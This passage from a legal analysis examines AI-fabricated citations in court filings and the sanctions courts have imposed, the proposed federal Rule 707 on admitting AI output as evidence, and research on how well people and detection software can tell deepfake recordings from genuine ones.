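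Aarons told Reuters that he had made an honest mistake. His client, who is serving a life sentence, now has a public defender. The witnesses were invented, whereas an ordinary summary error distorts something a real witness said. A lawyer who searched the trial transcript for their names would have found nothing.

Fabrications in expert declarations affect evidence more directly, because the judge may rely on the expert's sources. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (January 2025), Minnesota was defending a law restricting election deepfakes. Its expert, the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He said GPT-4o had filled in citation placeholders he had left in his draft. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that he had not meant to mislead her, but she excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one because the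 errors had destroyed his credibility.

The excluded declaration may have contained plenty of sound research, but a judge who isn't a specialist has to trust that an expert has read the work he cites, and Hancock had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury. Provinzino also suggested that lawyers may now need to ask witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output.

The error in *Concord v. Anthropic* (May 2025) was smaller. In a declaration, a data scientist at Anthropic cited a real article to support a sampling method. Anthropic's lawyers had used the company's AI model, Claude, to format the citation, and it supplied the wrong title and authors. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the passage that relied on the article and said that the mistake weakened the whole declaration. That seems proportionate, since the article existed and the court could still consider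 the rest of the testimony.

Few of the known AI fabrications in court filings concern evidence. Of 100 database entries dated 9–23 January and 22 April–6 May 2026, Charlotin marks only five as involving invented, misquoted or misrepresented exhibits or submissions, and nearly all the others concern law. The true difference may be smaller, because opponents and judges routinely look up cases but may not trace every factual statement to its source. Deliberate fakes, such as the AI video that led a California judge to dismiss the *Mendones* case in 2025, raise separate questions of proof.

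### Where the power to punish comes from

The first well-known ruling, *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), arose from an ordinary injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. After the airline and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they also had to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

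Castel relied on Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11. Under that rule, anyone who signs a court filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims have or are likely to have supporting evidence. If an AI agent writes in the crane brief that the manager warned Dana on Wednesday, the lawyer who signs the brief is still vouching for that fact.

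An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the filing. A judge can act without that grace period, but the federal appeals court in New York then generally requires a finding of bad faith. Castel therefore focused on how the lawyers behaved after the airline challenged the cases.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a partner at the law firm Butler Snow added unchecked ChatGPT citations to two discovery motions in a prisoner's lawsuit. Rule 11 doesn't cover discovery motions, so Judge Anna Manasco used the court's inherent power, recognised in *Chambers*, to control proceedings and punish bad faith. She removed three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly, referred them to the state bar and required them to give her order to clients, opponents and judges in their other cases. She chose these measures because fines and embarrassment had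 not stopped other lawyers from doing the same.

State disciplinary bodies can go further and suspend a lawyer from practice. In *People v. Crabill* (2023), a Colorado lawyer discovered fake citations before a hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days, according to Vaquill, a legal data company.

The English High Court heard two cases involving fictitious authorities together in June 2025. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a barrister had cited five authorities that did not exist. In the other case, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited were fictitious. The court said it could reprimand lawyers, make them pay costs, refer them to their regulators, start contempt proceedings or involve the police. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and decided against contempt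 proceedings, although it found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold.

### What the penalties look like now

The largest penalties have far exceeded the $5,000 in *Mata*. In March 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers a total of $30,000 for fake citations and misrepresentations in their appeal briefs. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, penalties and legal fees came to $110,204, the largest figure Vaquill found for an American lawyer in Charlotin's database. The filers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported, which the court called a cover-up.

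Judges can also remove the lawyer from the case or end the case. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs after three filings with false case citations (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Ending a case punishes the client, who usually didn't write the brief, so it is hard to justify unless the client took part or no lesser penalty would work.

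In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. It awarded nothing to the opposing lawyers, who had not noticed the fabrications before the court did. This gives opponents a good reason to check citations early, but it also leaves them with work the filer should have done.

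Courts tend to impose lighter penalties on lawyers who promptly admit the error. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026) and said it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court told lawyers who find an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and explain where the error came from.

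Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for AI errors in a filing. An apology can't give an opponent back the time spent looking for cases that don't exist. But lawyers would have less reason to admit errors if judges punished an early correction as harshly as a cover-up.

Courts do not penalize every mistake. In *Gharavi v. Google* (January 2026), a declaration cited a non-existent criminal case that had come from the research service Bloomberg Law. The court found that the error was neither reckless nor in bad faith and did not impose sanctions, according to Charlotin.

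### What the database can and cannot show

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Many of these cases ended without a sanction. The database covers court decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few cases where nobody confirmed that AI was used.

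Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill analysed in October, 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. People without legal training may give a chatbot a mistaken idea of the law, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that the model may base its answer on that mistake.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that 90 per cent of the law firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. Most law firms are small, so this doesn't prove that lawyers at small firms are more careless, though they do have fewer colleagues to check their work.

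Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, breaks down the US entries by year:

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All US entries | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented litigants | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Monetary sanctions | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Disciplinary referrals | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The share of cases with a monetary sanction fell by half, which is surprising given how much attention the large penalties received. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a decision on sanctions. Even so, a typical filer who gets caught doesn't face a penalty nearly as large as the Oregon award.

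The total has grown quickly, but the number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the apparent decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered.

Decisions take time to reach the database, however, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712. Robert's figures imply that the database now holds about 944 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin seems to have added roughly 230 older ones since. The fall between the first and third quarters is only 86, so late additions could easily erase it.

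Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted, so their error rate can't be calculated. Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged between 10 and 98 per cent of the same complaints depending on its settings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another*. If AI use has grown that fast, the chance that an AI-assisted filing contains a fabrication may have fallen while the number of court decisions about fabrications rose.

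A count of decisions also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and it can include errors that AI did not cause. In *State v. Smith* (December 2026), Nebraska's supreme court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. A different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed *Smith* as an AI incident (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #22*, 2026).

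### Are new rules needed?

Nebraska's court didn't need to know whether AI was involved, because lawyers' existing duty to verify their citations applies either way. It removed the fake cases and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for discipline. A California appeals court took the same view when it imposed a $7,500 sanction in December 2025. It held the lawyer who signed the brief responsible for its contents whether or not he had used AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025).

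Some judges have added their own requirements. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against traditional sources. Other judges require filers to disclose AI use. The Fifth Circuit considered a circuit-wide certification rule but declined to adopt one. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit required certification only from the sanctioned firm, for two years.

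Disclosure helps the judge see which filings might need a closer look. But AI is now part of ordinary search and word-processing software, so if everyone discloses it, the notice stops being useful. A careful lawyer may also worry that disclosing AI use will make the judge suspicious of an accurate brief.

Florida's supreme court took a better approach in May 2026. According to UNC Law Library, its amended rules require filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The requirement covers errors made by people as well as by AI. A lawyer's signature already implies most of this, but it may be new to people representing themselves.

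Liu and colleagues doubt that heavier sanctions will solve the problem. They argue that courts impose sanctions unevenly and only after the damage is done, and that self-represented litigants often don't know that AI invents cases or can't afford the databases needed to check. The figures for lawyers also suggest weak deterrence. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers in Vaquill's count, only 158 recorded a payment above $1, and the median was $3,000. A lawyer who doesn't expect to be caught may accept that risk. But nobody can tell how many lawyers started checking their citations because of *Mata*, so the number still being caught isn't enough to show that sanctions have failed.

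Making checks easier would probably help more than raising fines. Hicks describes a free service from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records. The service can't tell whether a case supports the point it is cited for, and its records have gaps. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an older Google model wrongly flagged 66 per cent of the genuine citations missing from those records.

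AI checkers can also compare quotations and legal claims with the cited cases. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some AI-written case summaries and tested several checkers on the mixture. An agent based on GPT-5 found 84 per cent of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found only 63 per cent of the errors, but only about one in four of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer could use either one to decide what to read first, but couldn't safely skip the passages it didn't flag.

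None of these citation services includes the interview with the crane company's former manager. Courts could make the facts in a brief as easy to check as the law by requiring every factual statement to cite the original evidence by page or recording time, and by refusing to accept an AI summary as the source. Appeal courts already expect references to the trial record. In the crane case, the lawyer who had to cite "recording, minute 31" for the claim about Dana would have a good reason to listen to that minute before signing.

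## When is AI output admissible as evidence in its own right?

A party can offer an AI system's conclusion as proof of a fact, whereas a brief only argues about the evidence. Suppose the worker's lawyers give an AI program the crane's sensor data, such as motor loads and stopping distances. The program reports an 87 per cent probability that the brake pads had worn below the safe limit by Tuesday, two days before the accident. A paralegal who knows nothing about brakes ran the program, and the lawyers want to show her printout to the jury.

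The jury has no original to check the figure against, so it can rely on the figure only if the program works, including on this type of crane. Whether anyone has to prove that to the judge depends on who presents the printout.

### The gap beside Rule 702

If an engineer relies on an AI program to testify that a part was worn, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 applies. The party offering her testimony must show that her method, including the program, is reliable, and the opposing party can cross-examine her about it. If a paralegal presents the program's printout instead, Rule 702 may not apply, because it governs expert testimony and she offers no opinion of her own. The May 2026 report by Furman gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". With a certificate under Rule 902(13), the party offering the output might not need a live witness.

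Other rules cover only part of this gap. Rule 701 stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialised knowledge, but the paralegal can reply that the opinion is the program's. The hearsay rule doesn't apply to a machine's output. Rule 901(b)(9) calls for proof that a process produces an accurate result, but the lawyers need to offer only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it does. Rule 403 allows the judge to exclude misleading evidence, though it favours letting evidence in.

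Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes in an abstract reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. Most judges would surely find some way to exclude that testimony. A neat chart of brake wear is more likely to be admitted, because it looks like ordinary data.

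### How courts have coped

The existing rules can work well when an expert is involved. In the *Celsius* bankruptcy (2023), a New York judge excluded a 172-page valuation report that an AI system had written in 72 hours on an expert's instructions, because nothing showed that the system was reliable.

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), Joshua Puloka, charged with killing three people outside a bar near Seattle, said he had acted in self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that a film editor had sharpened with AI software. The enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so about fifteen of every sixteen had no counterpart in what the camera recorded.

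Older software also adds pixels when it enlarges a picture, but it uses a fixed formula, typically blending the neighbouring pixels. It puts grey between a black pixel and a white one, so the enlarged picture stays blurred. An AI enhancer has learned from a large collection of other images what sharp pictures tend to look like. It may replace the blur with a crisp edge, and a viewer can't tell whether that edge was really there. In a self-defence case, a few such pixels could determine whether a hand seems to be holding a gun.

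Washington follows the *Frye* test of general acceptance, so the judge had to decide whose acceptance counted. The judge chose forensic video analysts, who need to know that each detail came from the scene, over film editors, who routinely use such tools to make a picture look good. The judge found that the analysts had not accepted the method. The film editor in the case also didn't know what images the developer had used to train the software. The judge excluded the enhanced video but left the original available.

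The court looked to the right field, but its ruling binds no other court, and a later tool might gain acceptance. Researchers could test such a tool by filming a scene with a good camera, blurring the footage, enhancing it with the software and counting the details that the software got wrong.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in upstate New York, a damages expert said he had used Microsoft Copilot, an ordinary chatbot, to cross-check his calculations. He couldn't recall what he had typed or which sources Copilot had used. The judge tested Copilot by asking it on different computers what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

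The calculation has one correct answer, and a spreadsheet would give the same result each time. Copilot's three answers differed, though only by about 0.3 per cent, which might not matter much in a damages claim. Even three identical answers wouldn't have proved Copilot right, because a system can repeat the same mistake. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing.

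In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal judge in New York was more lenient. The case concerned a tool whose head had come off, and an expert had asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a hammer head to its handle. The judge let him testify because he had consulted ChatGPT only after writing his report, which drew on decades of experience. The two rulings are compatible, since a court can ignore the chatbot's answer without weakening an opinion that doesn't depend on it. Experts would still do better to leave such cross-checks out, because a chatbot's agreement adds almost nothing to an opinion and gives the other side something to attack.

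Judges have more freedom when there is no jury. In *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education* (2024), a law firm supported its claim for legal fees with a ChatGPT estimate of a reasonable hourly rate. The federal judge gave the estimate no weight, partly because the firm hadn't identified the material ChatGPT had drawn on. The evidence rules don't apply at sentencing in Arizona, and at a hearing there in May 2025, a dead man's family played a video in which an AI likeness of him forgave his killer in words his sister had written. The judge said he loved the video and imposed a sentence of ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had requested.

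None of these rulings directly addresses the gap. In *Celsius*, *Puloka*, *Weber* and *Ferlito*, the judge could question an expert about their methods, and the other two cases had no jury. The Texas Supreme Court's *Hughey* ruling on AI-assisted deposition transcripts comes closer, because it puts the burden on the objector. The crane company has no video to check the brake-wear figure against, so the same burden would be much harder for it to meet.

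### The first draft of Rule 707

In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules first proposed a rule to close the gap. The judiciary published the draft, Rule 707, for comment in August 2025. The first of its two sentences applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied had a witness said the same thing. The second exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

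The committee considered amending Rule 702 instead. According to Furman, it decided against this because the rule had changed as recently as 2023 and because it covers experts of every kind, so a passage on machines would have looked out of place.

Furman counts 59 written comments on the draft rule by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. An agenda prepared by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives a total of more than 70, without a breakdown. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover a fax or an email, and some found the exemption for simple instruments vague. The draft didn't say at what point an instrument stops being simple. A modern bathroom scale, for example, contains a computer.

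Others opposed borrowing Rule 702's standards at all. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected for its January hearing, one witness objected that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into the world of algorithms. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, the researcher who co-wrote the reanalysis of the Redgrave document review, answered that judges and lawyers already know the Rule 702 factors and need guidance quickly (Grimm and Grossman, 2026). Separate standards would also have the odd result that the brake-wear program would face one test if the engineer presented it and another if the paralegal did.

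### What the redraft changed

In May 2026, the committee discussed a longer version that applies only to "artificial intelligence". It drops the exemption for simple instruments and states Rule 702's requirements instead of only referring to them.

The redraft also creates a presumption that lawyers offering something like the brake-wear printout need an expert. Ordinarily, they would have to provide one to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee had three versions in front of it:

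| | Expert needed to get the output admitted? | Expert needed in front of the jury? |
|---|---|---|
| Version One | Always | No |
| Version Two | Ordinarily | No |
| Version Three | Always | Yes |

Members preferred Version Two. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who advised the committee on the rule, pointed out that "providing" an expert does not have to mean live testimony. Parties already submit experts' written statements at hearings on Rule 702, so under Version Two an engineer could give the judge a signed statement without appearing before the jury.

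The lawyers would also have to give reasonable notice, early enough for the company to respond. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not learn until the trial has begun that they need such evidence. Another provision exempts facts so well established that a court may accept them without proof, which is called judicial notice. The committee's example is distances from Google Maps.

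The definition of AI, taken from a 2020 federal statute, covers a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This is still broad enough that a lawyer could argue it covers a breath-test machine, because the machine predicts the alcohol in a driver's blood from the alcohol in his breath. Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative, told the committee that many commonly used tools combine AI with other technology, and that her department defines AI differently.

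Rule 707 also covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Someone who types up an English recording usually isn't an expert, so most AI transcripts would fall outside the rule. An agent's summary of the site manager's interview probably would too. A machine translation might be covered, because courts commonly treat translators as experts. Much of the everyday AI processing in which the crane lawyers' errors arose would therefore fall outside the rule.

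### What the judge would examine

A committee note explains each federal evidence rule. It guides judges without binding them, and the note to the redraft contains most of the practical detail. It suggests that a judge consider:

- whether the input is sufficient, including whether the training data represents the people in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in conditions similar to those of the case
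- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it
- whether the opponent has enough information about how and why it works, comparable to what a human expert would disclose

Similar conditions are important because a system that is accurate in one setting may not be in another. If the brake-wear program's developer tested it on new tower cranes, the results might not hold for an old mobile crane with a worn sensor. The way people use a system also affects what its error rate means. Suppose facial recognition software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons. If police compare one photograph with a million faces, they should expect about 100 false matches. An expert could explain this to a judge,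 but a technician who ran the search might honestly report only that the software is 99.99 per cent accurate.

Several of the tools in recent disputes would have had trouble with the item on records. The expert in *Weber* had no record of his prompt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found in 2025 that Draft One deleted its first draft of each police report. The brake-wear lawyers would be in a much better position if they had kept the sensor file, the settings, the program's version and the complete output, because the company's expert could then look for where the analysis went wrong.

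The note is less clear about systems that nobody can explain. It says that a judge should exclude their output in most cases, but it allows the output in if an expert describes the training and shows a low error rate, for example through validation studies. Nobody can fully trace how a large neural network reaches an answer, so for much modern AI the exception could matter more than the rule. The exception seems sensible, provided that the system was tested under conditions like those in the case. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could observe its effects.

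The note also addresses the confusion in Rule 901(b)(9), which makes accuracy part of a test of authenticity. Output that passes Rule 702 or 707 would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but passing Rule 901(b)(9) would not be enough for admission. That order is sensible, but "automatically" goes slightly too far, because a program's reliability doesn't prove that the printout in court is the one it produced. Someone could have changed 37 per cent to 87. The paralegal would still need to testify that she ran the program and that the printout shows its output.

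Even after a judge admits the output, the company can challenge it in front of the jury. The note mentions contrary data, expert testimony and earlier inconsistent results, so a lawyer could use something like Copilot's three figures. It also suggests that the judge tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

### Is there a problem to solve?

The Justice Department would prefer not to have Rule 707. Shapiro told the May meeting that AI evidence offered without an expert was an "anticipatory problem" that had yet to appear in court. She argued that judges can already require experts under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. The department also has a practical reason to object, because federal prosecutors rely on many technical tools and a broadly defined rule could require an expert for software that courts now accept without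 argument.

Rule 611 is a weak substitute because it does not address reliability. A careful judge might use it to require an expert, while another might admit the same printout without a hearing.

Furman reports that the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association already see the problem, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender who raised the Cellebrite example, told the committee that her colleagues are encountering such evidence now. Roth added that a judge today could admit, through an ordinary witness and without Rule 702 scrutiny, a program's conclusion about who someone's key contacts are.

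The lack of published rulings doesn't settle this dispute. Most criminal cases end in a plea, and a defence lawyer who assumes a printout is routine data won't object to it, so no judge will write an opinion. But the groups that want the rule can't show how often this happens. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, has surveyed federal judges about deepfakes. A similar survey of judges and defenders about AI conclusions offered without an expert would give the committee firmer evidence.

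Business groups have raised different objections. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, supports keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but urged the committee to reject the rule. The foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the August text would "open the door to more unreliable testimony, not less". Lawyers for Civil Justice, which speaks for companies and defence lawyers, wanted the committee's autumn discussion to start with whether the rule is necessary. The group's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* also asks how a rule could stay workable for companies as the technology changes.

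The cost also affects people who sue companies. If an engineer would cost more than a modest claim is worth, the crane worker's lawyers might have to drop good evidence. But the same protection would apply if the company's own software indicated that the worker had caused the accident.

### Would the rule invite AI evidence without experts?

The Washington Legal Foundation worries that Rule 707 would show lawyers how to present AI conclusions without anyone to cross-examine. At present, a cautious lawyer may hire an expert because she isn't sure a judge will accept the printout alone. A clear test for printouts could encourage her to save money by not hiring one.

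Roth rejected this in a February 2026 comment letter. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes her reply that "the status quo already allows this". She has the better argument on the text of the rules. Rule 707 would add a requirement without removing any, so the crane lawyers would have to prove more than they do now.

The worry makes more sense as a prediction about judges. Some judges may now refuse such evidence, perhaps because they read Rule 701 or 702 as requiring an expert for any technical conclusion. In their courtrooms, a rule describing how to admit AI output without an expert would be more permissive than current practice. The August text could be read as such a rule because it didn't say whether the proponent needed an expert to establish reliability. The redraft mostly resolves the worry because it would require an expert in all but exceptional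 cases.

Under Version Two, the jury might still see AI output without an expert there to answer questions about it. The engineer could satisfy the judge before trial and then not testify, leaving the paralegal to show the jury the 87 per cent figure. If the company's lawyers ask whether a faulty sensor could have produced that figure, the paralegal won't know. The committee concedes in its note that the lack of cross-examination "is a concern", and Version Three would have required an expert at trial for this reason.

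Version Three would require a live expert even for a program that both sides' experts trust. Furman notes that it would also make Rule 707 largely redundant, because Rule 702 would apply every time. The committee could instead let the opponent insist that the expert attend trial, and allow the printout alone if the opponent doesn't. This would keep cross-examination available where reliability is in dispute and avoid the expense elsewhere.

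### Other ways to close the gap

Bellin proposes treating AI statements as hearsay. Witnesses generally can't repeat another person's statement to prove that it is true, and under his proposal they couldn't repeat an AI system's statement for that purpose unless an exception applied. This would stop the officer from quoting ChatGPT and wouldn't require a new reliability test. Rule 807, which admits trustworthy hearsay when no other exception fits, could let in the output of a well-tested program.

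Other exceptions fit less well. Courts admit what people say in sudden excitement, on the theory that they had no time to make up a lie, but this reasoning doesn't apply to software. The business records exception could admit too much. If the crane company's maintenance software routinely produced AI reports that the brakes were fine, the company might offer them as business records, and the worker would have to show they were untrustworthy. Bellin's approach would work best for casual chatbot answers, while Rule 707 suits specialist programs that someone can test.

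Ontario has chosen a more flexible approach for civil cases. Under draft rules described in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026), a court may require a party offering acknowledged AI evidence to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to support its validity and reliability. The judges are particularly concerned about unrepresentative samples and discrimination that the province's human rights code prohibits.

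Ontario's draft puts more emphasis on prompts than the American note does. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the draft, gives the example of asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the employee's lack of productivity. The second prompt implies that the employee was less productive. Prompts may also reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the draft gives the opponent no automatic right to see them, but a party that withholds them risks being unable to use the evidence. This seems fair to a party that chose to rely on the output, though it leaves a lot to judges' discretion and makes outcomes hard for lawyers to predict. The draft was with Ontario's attorney general in early November 2026, and Lauwers expected revised text that month.

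### Where the American draft stands

The committee decided in May 2026 that its changes were large enough to need a second round of public comment, but chose not to start one yet. Members agreed unanimously to put Version Two and draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, before technical experts and practising lawyers at the autumn meeting. PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May* lists that meeting for 15 October in Boston.

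Bellin writes in an abstract published on the day of that meeting that the proposed federal rule did not survive public comment. That is true of the August 2025 text. The redraft has not been adopted or sent out for comment. By November, Law360 was reporting that officials were close to shelving the AI project, citing worries about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee's parent body, which must approve any draft before publication, next meets on 5 January 2027.

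Delay has some advantages, since a definition written in 2026 could look dated by the time it took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away, and suggested the wait might show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. If the judiciary published the redraft in August 2027, it would take effect in December 2029 on the usual timetable.

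Until then, the crane company's lawyers can ask for a hearing on the brake-wear printout before trial. They can argue that the printout is in substance expert opinion, whoever presents it, and ask the worker's lawyers the questions in the committee's note. The judge may use those questions but doesn't have to, so the worker's lawyers would be wise to bring the engineer.

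## Can anyone tell whether a recording is genuine?

Suppose the crane company accepts that the worker's lawyers have quoted minute 31 correctly, but says that the former manager never spoke those words and that someone made the recording with a voice-cloning program. The lawyers can have people or software examine the sound, and they can trace the file's history back to the phone that recorded the interview. Examining the sound has become less dependable as fakes have improved, so a lot now depends on whether anyone kept a record of that history.

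### What people can see and hear

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), the participants did slightly worse than chance overall. They scored at chance on images and audio, and below chance on video and text. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fabricated.

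Legal training made no difference, and people were poor at recognizing when they were wrong. They were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Their confidence fell after they finished the task, but the drop was only weakly related to how well each person had done. A juror who feels certain that a recording is real is therefore not much more likely to be right.

With only 28 items, a different selection could have changed the score somewhat. But Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with video in *Reality Perception Gap*. They showed 22 clips, 12 of them fake, to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. The viewers were right 54.7 per cent of the time, barely more than the 54.5 per cent they would have scored by calling every clip fake. The specialists did no better than the students, though a group of 13 is too small to settle whether expertise helps.

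Besides the recording itself, jurors usually hear who made it and whether it fits the other evidence. In the crane case, they might also hear from colleagues who have known the manager's voice for years. This testimony is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a voice clone copies the features that a colleague would recognise.

### How detection software works

Developers train a detector on large collections of real and fake media until it learns which measurable features separate the two. Some detectors look for faint repeating patterns in fine texture, which image generators leave when they enlarge a picture and remove noise. Others measure how a video changes from frame to frame. A newer kind uses a general AI model that can describe a scene and judge whether it makes sense.

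A detector gives each recording a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a recording counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

Liu and colleagues tested 18 video detectors on 10,000 clips, about 70 per cent of them fake. They used recent generators, then put every clip through simulated uploads to services such as WhatsApp and TikTok. With the threshold set so that only 1 per cent of genuine clips raised an alarm, no detector caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes. Detectors score above 97 per cent on some older test collections. The table shows four of the 18, with the human viewers for comparison:

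| | What it examines | Fakes caught | Genuine clips flagged | Fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Change between frames | 74% | 44% | 1% |
| WaveRep | Fine texture | 12% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Skyra-RL | Content of the scene | 28% | 2.5% | 11% |
| FIRE | Errors when software rebuilds the image | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| People (22 clips) | | 45% | 33% | – |

The two middle columns use each detector's own default threshold. FIRE caught every fake because it called every clip fake.

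### Why laboratory scores fall

Compression is a major reason detectors fail. When a messaging app shrinks a video, it discards fine detail that viewers won't miss, but that detail often contains the traces left by AI generation. Liu and colleagues measured the effect as the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine clip, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector WaveRep scored 0.93 before compression and close to 0.5 after five rounds of it. Another detector, D3, was weak even before compression but stayed at about 0.69 throughout.

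About 60 per cent of the clips in the main test had gone through at least five rounds, which is more than many exhibits go through. A video sent once by WhatsApp might be easier to judge, and one copied straight from the phone might be easier still.

Detectors do worse on newer generators even without compression, because a detector learns the traces of the programs that made its training examples. Skyra-RL scored 0.74 on an older collection but 0.63 on the new, uncompressed clips. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors also lost about half their score on an earlier collection of fakes that had spread on social media in 2024, and that no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy on it.

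Ordinary cameras can also make genuine footage look synthetic. A phone may repeatedly refocus, skew fast-moving objects or produce grainy pictures in the dark. On real videos with such effects, the detector D3's false alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher than on other real videos. Detectors that judge the scene's content missed more fakes in crime, accident and CCTV footage. One of them, Ivy-xDetector, caught only about a third as many fakes there as it did elsewhere. Such footage, which courts see a lot of, normally has poor picture quality and chaotic movement, so a fake doesn't stand out.

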